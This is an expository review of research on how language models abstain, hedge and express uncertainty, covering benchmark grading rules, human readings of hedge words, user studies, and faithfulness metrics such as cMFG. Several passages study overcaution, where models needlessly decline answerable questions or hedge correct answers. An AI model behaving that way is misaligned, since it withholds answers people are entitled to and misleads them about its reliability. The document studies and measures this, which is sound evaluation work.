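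Researchers often publish precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, instead of the needless abstention rate. Precision was close to 100% for most models and datasets in AbstentionBench, but it depends on the mix of prompts. In the example with 200 prompts, precision is 80/90, or 89%. With 900 answerable prompts instead of 100, the same model would decline 90 of them and its precision would fall to 80/170, or 47%, even though its two error rates would stay the same.

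It is also harder to judge whether an abstention is needless when the model answers from memory, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions in SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess instead, its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, which suggests that it could have answered about one in eleven of the declined questions correctly. The other abstentions didn't deprive the user of a correct answer. An evaluator can identify the needless abstentions by asking each declined question again and requiring a best guess.

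### What the Gemini hedging score leaves out

Google's 2023 hedging test used only unanswerable prompts. The *Gemini* report gives a final score of 69.3%, meaning the model failed to decline 30.7% of the time. Because the test had no answerable prompts, it could not measure how often the model declined needlessly.

This matters because a similar kind of training made MACAW reject many sound questions. Google's closed-book results don't rule out the same problem in Gemini. Declining more often could even have contributed to the fall in inaccurate responses, because a refusal contains few claims that could be wrong. Google could have checked this by testing both versions of the model on answerable counterparts of the hedging prompts and counting how often each declined.

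Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report highlights SimpleQA, FACTS Grounding and a Vectara leaderboard as factuality tests, none of which focuses on unanswerable prompts.

### "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1952"

Many responses neither decline nor give a firm answer. For example, a model asked when something happened might reply, "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1952." The grade for this reply depends on the test's rules, whether or not the year is correct.

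| Rules | Hedged and wrong ("I think it was 1952") | Hedged and right ("I think it was 1954") |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Correct |
| AA-Omniscience | Probably incorrect, possibly not attempted | Probably correct, possibly not attempted |
| HalluScore | Error, but not a hallucination | No hallucination |
| AbstentionBench | Probably an abstention | Probably an abstention |

Wei and colleagues told SimpleQA's automatic grader to accept a hedged answer if it is right and to mark a hedged false statement as incorrect. A vague answer counts as not attempted. If the correct number is 120,000, "around 100k" gets that grade because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer. By the same reasoning, if 1952 is the wrong year, "around 1952" might count as not attempted, while "I think it was 1952" would be marked incorrect.

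Under AA-Omniscience's original 2025 instructions, an answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect, and an answer is "not attempted" if it is missing or if the model states that it doesn't know or needs more information. But Jackson and colleagues include an example, graded as not attempted, in which the model states that it is "not aware" who proposed a thought experiment and then offers two names, one of them correct. The rule and the example don't settle how to grade "I'm not certain" followed by one year, so a grader could reasonably choose either label.

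*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) treats a wrong answer as an ordinary error if it expresses uncertainty, and its annotators label cautious answers "no hallucination". Phrases such as "many people believe" are an exception and count as hallucinations. "Many people believe it was 1952" would be a hallucination, but "I think it was 1952, though I'm not certain" would not. This is probably because the first sentence reports other people's beliefs without expressing doubt.

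"I don't know" also counts as not hallucinating, so a model that answered all 827 questions this way would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

AbstentionBench's judge checks for caveats and expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the response also contains an answer. Both replies would probably count as needless abstentions, since the question has an answer.

These rules can produce very different rates from the same responses. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives 40 firm correct answers, 10 hedged correct answers, 20 firm wrong answers, 20 hedged wrong answers, and no answer to the remaining 10.

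| Published measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, incorrect answers | 40/100 | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, if hedged answers count as attempts | 40/50 | 80% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, if they count as not attempted | 20/60 | 33% |
| HalluScore hallucination rate | 20/100 | 20% |

Real results can differ just as much. GPT-5 had a factual hallucination rate of 25% on HalluScore and 81% on AA-Omniscience. Part of the gap is because the AA-Omniscience rate leaves out correct answers. The rest could come from the questions, the language or the treatment of hedges, but the published rates don't show how much each contributes. Both tests ask for short answers, so hedges may matter less than in ordinary conversation.

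Even two scores on the same questions may not be comparable. *Cortex* (2026) uses SimpleQA with a different grading prompt and describes its "not attempted" label as covering uncertain answers. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) must ignore hedging words and treat even a random guess as an attempt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) keeps SimpleQA's rules but records a question as "not attempted" when the grader fails to return a valid grade, so technical failures can be counted as declining to answer.

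A safer approach is to count hedged answers separately. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that altered models' internal activity to make them abstain on answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 abstained 88% of the time, but it also attempted an answer in most of those responses. It gave no answer at all in only 28% of cases.

Khoeurn and colleagues label each response as a refusal, a hedge or an answer. Their own system often hedged on the unanswerable questions, so it looks cautious if hedges count as abstentions and unreliable if they count as answers. A simpler system refused the unanswerable questions but also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. The test had only ten unanswerable questions, and even a perfect score on those would be consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. The study is therefore better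 evidence for labelling hedges separately than for ranking the two systems.

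## What makes a hedge appropriate?

Counting hedged answers separately shows how often a model hedges, but not whether it should have. Suppose a model answers that Ada Verlin, the invented chemist, "probably" won the Hartmann Prize in 1987. Researchers could judge that "probably" by any of four standards:

- **Calibration.** The hedge is appropriate if the claims that the model marks with "probably" turn out true about as often as the word suggests, say 70% of the time.
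- **Intrinsic confidence.** The hedge should match how strongly the model favours 1987. Researchers usually estimate this by asking the question many times and counting how often the model gives the same year.
- **Public evidence.** "Probably" fits if the available sources make 1987 likely but leave some doubt.
- **The reader's belief.** People who read the answer should end up about as sure of it as they ought to be, and act accordingly.

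### When the standards conflict

Imagine the model gives 1987 in all 20 attempts, although the prize's records and every encyclopedia give 1989. When the model is this consistent, it is right 80% of the time.

| Standard | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|
| Calibration | "Probably 1987", because 80% of such answers are right |
| Intrinsic confidence | "1987", without a hedge |
| Public evidence | "1989" |
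| The reader's belief | Any wording that leads readers to check the year before relying on it |

The opposite case also causes conflict. If the model is uncertain between the two years and happens to answer 1989, a hedge is appropriate given its intrinsic confidence, even though any encyclopedia gives the correct year.

Calibration is the standard in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* and in much other work on confidence. It helps users judge how far to trust an answer, and researchers can test it with an ordinary answer key. But calibration is measured over groups of answers, and the result depends on which answers are grouped together. A model that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about famous prizes and 50% of the time about obscure ones.

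Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that hedges should reflect intrinsic confidence, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again and "I am uncertain" means it might give a conflicting one. They consider this goal achievable because a model's confidence depends only on its internal state, whereas the model has no direct access to the truth. They call confident falsehoods like the 1987 answer "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

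Researchers who study summaries and paraphrases usually judge a hedge by the evidence in the source. In the 2026 study of reworded radiology reports, for example, the radiologist had already chosen the hedge, and the model was supposed to keep it. This standard is also useful for questions that science hasn't settled, because a model can repeat one side of a dispute every time.

Other researchers measure readers' beliefs directly, since a warning is useless if people ignore or misunderstand it.

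### Hedges that express no doubt

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many categories have vague boundaries and that hedges can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Someone who calls a tomato "sort of a vegetable" may know everything about tomatoes. The hedge describes how well the tomato fits the category, so a program that counts "sort of" as doubt will misclassify it. AI researchers usually mean something closer to Bruce Fraser's later account, in which hedges show how committed speakers are to a claim.

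Wording can strengthen a claim as well as weaken it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) gives the example "You misunderstood this paragraph". Adding "I am sure that" strengthens the claim, while "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" weakens it. But a student who says the weaker version to a professor may have no doubt and simply want to be polite.

People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences, according to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review. They also hedge to protect themselves, because they lose more credibility if a firm claim proves wrong. Listeners partly correct for this hedging. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common, apparently because they expected speakers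 to soften bad news.

Social setting also affects how models hedge. Ulmer and colleagues gave the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, now outdated, in several roles. Without a role, most of the models stated their confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Because the questions were the same, differences in the models' knowledge can't explain the change.

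Ulmer and colleagues propose that models should express uncertainty in a more "anthropomimetic" (human-imitating) way, but without copying every human habit. They want a model to use similar phrases for similarly likely claims, adapt to the user and explain why it is unsure. A model that also copied human politeness might hedge more with a consultant than with a junior nurse, and neither could tell how much doubt the hedge expressed. Evaluators can detect this by asking the same questions in several social settings.

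Research on language models has mostly avoided everyday hedges. Of the 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% used numbers to express confidence, and only 19% considered hedges that form a natural part of the answer.

### Putting numbers on hedges

Researchers need to know what people take "probably" to mean before they can check whether it is calibrated. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States about 14 uncertainty phrases. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated how likely the speaker thought the statement was to be true, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Participants couldn't know whether the statements were true, so their own knowledge was unlikely to affect their estimates.

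As a group, the readers ranked the phrases in a sensible order, but they rarely chose the same number. The most popular number for a phrase matched a randomly chosen reader's answer only 27.6% of the time on average, and a typical reader's own answer did so 17.6% of the time. Many of these disagreements were small, since a reader's average for a phrase was about nine points from the group's.

Language models are an imperfect substitute for such readers. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with trivia statements that were clearly true or false. On average, the six models whose readings best matched people's gave the same phrase a value seven points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, while people's readings changed much less.

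A single average can also hide a split between readers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared 19 models with a summary of 20 older human studies. On average, people took "possible" to mean about a 37% chance, but some put it near zero and others near 50%. The models averaged about 51%. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85%, so an evaluator can't get one by subtracting the other from 100%.

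Many researchers assign one number to each hedging phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings each. It runs from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. They used the table to convert hedges by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into confidence scores. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems.

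Duan and colleagues then recalculated the table for models, giving each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers were right. The new table shows how likely an answer is to be right when a model calls it "possible", but a reader who doesn't have the table and takes the word in its ordinary sense will still misjudge the answer. Recalculating the table can therefore improve a model's calibration score without making its hedges any clearer to readers.

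Most of these phrase lists are short and leave out longer wordings such as "I'm not entirely certain, but I believe". The dataset in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* covers many more. GPT-5 and three other models wrote answers to SimpleQA questions at five levels of confidence, and five crowd workers rated each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100.

The researchers then discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings. They identified reliable workers, who had followed the instruction to rate refusals as 0. For each confidence level, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average. This left 12,762 ratings. Only 1,622 answers still had at least three ratings, and just 64 of those answers expressed high confidence.

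This screening removes careless ratings, but it also removes ratings from careful readers who interpret a phrase differently. It also drops an answer written to sound very sure if most people read it as only fairly sure. The dataset is therefore reasonable for estimating a typical reading, but not for measuring how much readers disagree.

Terranova and colleagues preserved more of the variation by asking for a range instead of one number. GPT-5 mini wrote 80 hedged answers in each of seven languages, and native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer could express. The team excluded unreliable annotators, which left seven to ten per language and about 5,000 judgements in total. A single reader's range averaged 23 points in English, 22 in Italian and 29 in Hindi, which is more than a fifth of the scale in each language.

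The values also differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to the least confident answers, while Japanese speakers gave relatively low values to the most confident ones. The wording may explain part of this, because GPT-5 mini's phrases may not be equally strong in every language. There were also only seven Hindi speakers, so one or two unusual readers could shift their average. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that values from English readers apply to translated hedges.

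### What readers do with a hedge

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
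| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then come from four people's answers and could easily be chance, unlike the gap between "not sure" and "completely sure".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a more realistic task. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of its eight answers were wrong. One of the three groups shown AI answers saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" or "There is uncertainty, but".

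| | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "There is uncertainty" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

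The first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the model's answers and raised their accuracy. "There is uncertainty" had smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance. Hedges also prompted some people to check the answers. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

These hedges were random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They helped mainly because the system was wrong half the time and any added caution was useful. People without the AI still did best, so the hedges only partly offset the harm from its wrong answers.

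Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell which answers to trust. In their first experiment, 122 people read models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The team used AUC to measure how well these estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

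Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Confidence scores calculated from the models' probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the selected questions, so readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident.

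In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations in which the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their confidence rose with the model's stated certainty and with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them identify errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and its hedge, a difference that could be due to chance. Length can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate, much as assertive wording makes annotators miss errors.

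Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is encouraging but simulated, since no participant used a system whose hedges were consistently informative.

Better judgement did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate in the matched subset. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A hedge is more useful to someone who can check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

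### The cost of too much hedging

A hedge on a correct answer can lead the reader to reject it. Kim, Liao and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within the "There is uncertainty" group. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 94.8% with unhedged answers and 83.1% with hedged ones. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 32.8% with unhedged answers and 48.0% with hedged ones.

These figures give a rough estimate of when a hedge is worthwhile. If an answer has a chance p of being right, hedging it changes the reader's expected accuracy by

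15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p percentage points.

The result is positive when p is below about 57%. For "I'm not sure", which did less harm to correct answers, the threshold is around 70%. If a system were right 90% of the time and attached "There is uncertainty" to every answer, its readers' accuracy would fall by about nine points. These estimates come from only eight questions, and readers might learn to ignore a hedge that appears every time. Still, the estimates show why an evaluator should count hedges on correct answers as well as missing hedges on wrong ones.

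Constant hedging also makes the hedges uninformative. Yona and colleagues describe a system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to find the errors.

Refusing to answer when unsure also withholds correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate and well-calibrated confidence scores, which had an AUC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, near the top of the results they reviewed, it would still withhold about 28%. They see hedging as a way to keep those answers available while warning readers about the risk of error.

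### Can honest uncertainty sustain trust?

Yona and colleagues argue that people can trust an imperfect model if it communicates its uncertainty honestly. They compare it to a doctor who doesn't know everything but earns patients' trust by separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses. Like Kim, Gal and colleagues, they count only confident errors as hallucinations, so they treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

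The comparison works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to the truth. Patients would stop trusting a doctor whose firm diagnoses were often wrong, however sincere the doctor was. A model whose wording perfectly matches its intrinsic confidence can have the same problem. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the training that turns a base model into an assistant can make it overconfident. Their proposal therefore requires checking separately whether the wording matches the model's confidence and whether that confidence predicts accuracy.

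Kim, Liao and colleagues found some support for the objection that users prefer decisive answers. "I'm not sure" made people want to use the system less, but "There is uncertainty" did not, and neither phrase significantly changed how trustworthy people considered the system. Yona and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a model can hedge one doubtful date or line of code without weakening the whole answer. They exclude creative writing from their proposal.

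The experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues doesn't settle the disagreement, because its hedges were random and each person used the system only once. Research on human speakers offers some support for Yona and colleagues. According to Ulmer and colleagues, confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. In an earlier experiment with a music-recommendation chatbot, which Kim, Liao and colleagues cite, accurate confidence signals increased trust the most. Choosing a song involves little risk, so the result may not apply to medical or legal advice.

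Users also need to know why a model is unsure. Yona and colleagues distinguish a question that is ambiguous from a fact that the model doesn't know. A user who reads "It depends which Hartmann Prize you mean" can clarify the question, while one who reads "I don't recall the year" can look it up. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 20.7% of participants who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw "There is uncertainty". The second group more often blamed conflicting evidence or a hard question. If a model says "There is uncertainty" when the evidence is clear and only its own knowledge is lacking, readers can have the right level of doubt about the answer but wrongly think the evidence is unclear.

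## How is the match between wording and confidence scored?

To test whether a hedge reflects a model's intrinsic confidence, researchers need to measure how certain each claim sounds and how strongly the model favours it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure and compare the two, and several later studies build on it. They call their score faithful response uncertainty, where "faithful" means true to the model's own confidence, not to a source document.

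### Scoring a single answer

Suppose someone asks a model when Ada Verlin, the invented chemist, won the Hartmann Prize, and it answers "I think it was 1987." The method has five steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** A judge model takes out the claim without its hedge: "Verlin won the Hartmann Prize in 1987."
2. **Rate its decisiveness.** The judge estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, going only by the wording. Its instructions include sample ratings, such as 0.8 for "I think".
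3. **Ask again.** The researchers put the same question to the model 20 more times, letting its answers vary.
4. **Estimate the confidence.** The judge checks which of the new answers contradict the claim. Intrinsic confidence is one minus the share that do. If 8 of the 20 give a different year, it is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.
5. **Compare the two numbers.** For a response with several claims, the gaps are averaged:

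faithfulness = 1 − mean of |decisiveness − confidence|

With a confidence of 0.6, the score depends on the wording as follows:

| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 1987." | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "I think it was 1987." | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "I'm not really sure, but I think it may have been 1987." | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If all 20 new answers had agreed on 1987, the confidence would be 1.0 and the order of the scores would reverse, falling from 1.0 for the unhedged answer to 0.6 for the most hedged one. The formula therefore penalises needless hedges as much as missing ones, and it does not use the true year.

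Yona and colleagues count contradictions because correct answers can differ in detail. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are different answers to where Barack Obama was born, but they don't conflict. But under the judge's instructions, a refusal also counts as "no contradiction", so a model that answered "1987" once and then declined 20 times would get a confidence of 1.0.

### Averaging over confidence levels

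A plain average of these scores depends on how hard the questions are. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which might be 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones.

Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results, so each band counts equally however many answers it contains. For a model that never hedges, the band averages run from about 0.05 to about 0.95, so its cMFG is about 0.5.

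The paper treats 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to confidence, but other uninformative strategies score higher. These figures follow from the formula if all ten bands contain answers:

| Strategy | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Never hedge | 0.50 |
| Start every answer with "I think" (0.8) | 0.66 |
| Pick a decisiveness between 0 and 1 at random | 0.67 |
| Give every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 | 0.75 |
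| Match every hedge to the confidence | 1.00 |

The paper also gives 0.5 as the score for random decisiveness, but that holds only if the wording switches between complete certainty and complete doubt. A cMFG of 0.7 could come from partly informative hedges or from nearly the same hedge on every answer. Reporting the correlation between decisiveness and confidence alongside cMFG would help readers tell these two cases apart.

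A very consistent model may have no low-confidence answers, which leaves some bands empty. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), filling empty bands with 0.5 penalises such a model unfairly. If its confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and its wording matches perfectly, it scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.7. The paper's revised measure, cMFG*, averages only over the model's actual range of confidence. If that is a simple average, a model that never hedged would score 0.8 over the same range, so 0.5 would no longer be the right baseline.

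### Checking the decisiveness judge

Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra as the judge. To check its decisiveness ratings, they added phrases such as "highly likely" to 100 answers and compared the judge's average rating for each phrase with a survey of how people interpret it. The ratings broadly matched the survey. To check its confidence estimates, they labelled contradictions by hand for 100 examples, and the scores based on those labels had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's.

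The decisiveness ratings did much worse in a later check. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, added hedges to 300 answers and found a correlation of 0.21 between the original setup's ratings and the survey. They tried seven judge models with different instructions, and the best combination reached 0.67, and 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

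The weak result matters little for answers without hedges, which a judge is unlikely to misread. It casts more doubt on the 2024 scores for models that hedged.

### From the 2024 results to MetaFaith

The 2024 study tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two question sets: PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which comes from Google searches. Without instructions to hedge, the models expressed no uncertainty and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and the next best was 0.63. Only the 0.70 is higher than the 0.66 a model could get by starting every answer with "I think".

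Those models are obsolete, but the problem persists. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. They changed the confidence estimate so that it depends on whether each new answer supports the claim, which also reduces the problem with refusals. Without instructions to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Even with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

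Some of the low averages are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on HaluEval, which is impossible if all ten bands contain answers. The gap can't exceed 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, for example, and the lowest possible score over all ten bands is about 0.2. The 0.00 probably comes from only one or two low-confidence bands.

MetaFaith itself is a way of writing better instructions. A language model writes a prompt that describes the tested model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues also tested the examples without that description. On PopQA, with prompts written by GPT-4o, the scores were:

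| | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The examples account for about half to four-fifths of the improvement. Human annotators preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. Still, none of these scores is higher than the 0.75 that uniform hedging could earn, so they aren't enough to show that the models had learned when to hedge.

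### Training models to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, uses the model's own answers as training data:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. Estimate the confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradict it.
3. Look up a matching hedge in a table based on studies of human readers. For example, 0.55 to 0.70 becomes "likely" and 0.80 to 0.90 becomes "very likely".
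4. Add the hedge, either within the sentence or at the end, and train the model on the result.

The training data contain no information about which answers are correct. The aim is to change how the model words its answers while leaving the answers themselves alone. On a separate set of PopQA questions, cMFG rose substantially:

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to hedge | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
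| Instructed to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 13B model with in-sentence hedges did almost as well on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on all three sets.

The judge, GPT-5, rated decisiveness using the same kind of table that supplied the training hedges. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with labels for 100 answers, which the team had also assigned by following the table. The check therefore shows that GPT-5 could apply the table, but it didn't test whether readers would understand the hedges the same way.

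Some of the hedges would puzzle a reader. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the 13B model answered that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". About 54% of its PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". These phrases fit the numerical scale because they mark claims that most of the model's other answers contradict. But someone who asks for a name gets only one that the model rates as unlikely. If that name is right, calling it "impossible" makes the answer firmly wrong.

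### Does a model use each hedge consistently?

A model might consistently use "perhaps" for the same level of confidence, but not the level the word usually conveys. Its users could then learn what the word means in its answers, even though a judge who reads it in the ordinary sense would give the model a low score.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each hedge. They treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too, and ignored any marker that appeared fewer than ten times. They then measured how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences.

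For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 for questions from a different one. The predictions were worse on different datasets for all 13 models, though for some only slightly. A model's "perhaps" may therefore mean something different in its answers about science than in its answers to trivia questions.

Liu and Cohan also tested whether the hedges, ranked from least to most confident, kept the same order from one dataset to the next. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order never changes.

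| | Hedged and unhedged sentences | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Much of the apparent consistency comes from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. On hedged sentences alone, most models were much less consistent about which hedge expressed more confidence, although one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored 0.78.

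Prediction error can also be low because a model has nearly the same average confidence whichever marker it uses. Its confidence is then easy to predict, but readers learn little from its choice of marker. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but the standard deviation of average confidence across its markers was only about 8% of the mean.

A MetaFaith-style prompt reduced the variation between markers in all four models tested with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. Such prompts also raise cMFG, and part of that increase may come from models hedging more uniformly.

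### Hedge-word lists and stated percentages

The cheapest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this for models' explanations of moral verdicts. They counted confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted uncertain ones such as "perhaps" and "seems", and divided by the length of the text:

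net stance = 100 × (confident words − uncertain words) / total words

A 50-word answer with one "perhaps" and no confident words scores −2. Scoring this way is fast, and anyone can repeat it exactly. It works for comparing the overall tone of many similar texts, which is how van Nuenen and Sachdeva used it.

Counting hedges with a simple word list is less suitable for judging individual answers. It counts "appears" as a hedge in "she appears in two films" and misses "don't quote me on this". The count also doesn't show which claim a hedge belongs to, or whether the model had any reason for doubt.

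Another approach is to ask the model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then check the answers against an answer key. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size, to get the expected calibration error. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers and gets 45 right (75%), then states 60% in 40 answers and gets 24 right (60%). Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

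This avoids having to interpret hedges, but it tests a different behaviour. A model may give a sensible percentage when asked and still write its ordinary answers without hedging. This approach also compares confidence with the truth instead of the model's own consistency, and the two standards can differ considerably. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested three methods for aligning confidence with accuracy. Without them, cMFG was between 0.51 and 0.62. Two of the methods, Fact-and-Reflection and Shifting Attention to Relevance, lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.29. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to fit its accuracy on sample questions, had mixed effects, with scores between 0.47 and 0.69.

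### UNCLE and uncertainty in long answers

Most of this research uses short questions with one claim per answer. Long answers are harder to compare because each model chooses what to include, and an answer that leaves out everything doubtful has nothing to hedge. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by naming the facts that each answer must cover. One prompt asks for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta*, including its length, original language, production designer and producer. The set has 3,932 such prompts about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Every fact also has its own short question and a reference answer from the database Wikidata.

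Yang and colleagues first ask each short question five times. If the model is right at least once, the fact counts as known, otherwise as unknown. GPT-4o then labels each fact in the model's long answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, which gives five measures:

- **Factual accuracy:** the share of firmly stated facts that are correct.
- **Uncertain accuracy:** the share of facts marked uncertain that the model really doesn't know.
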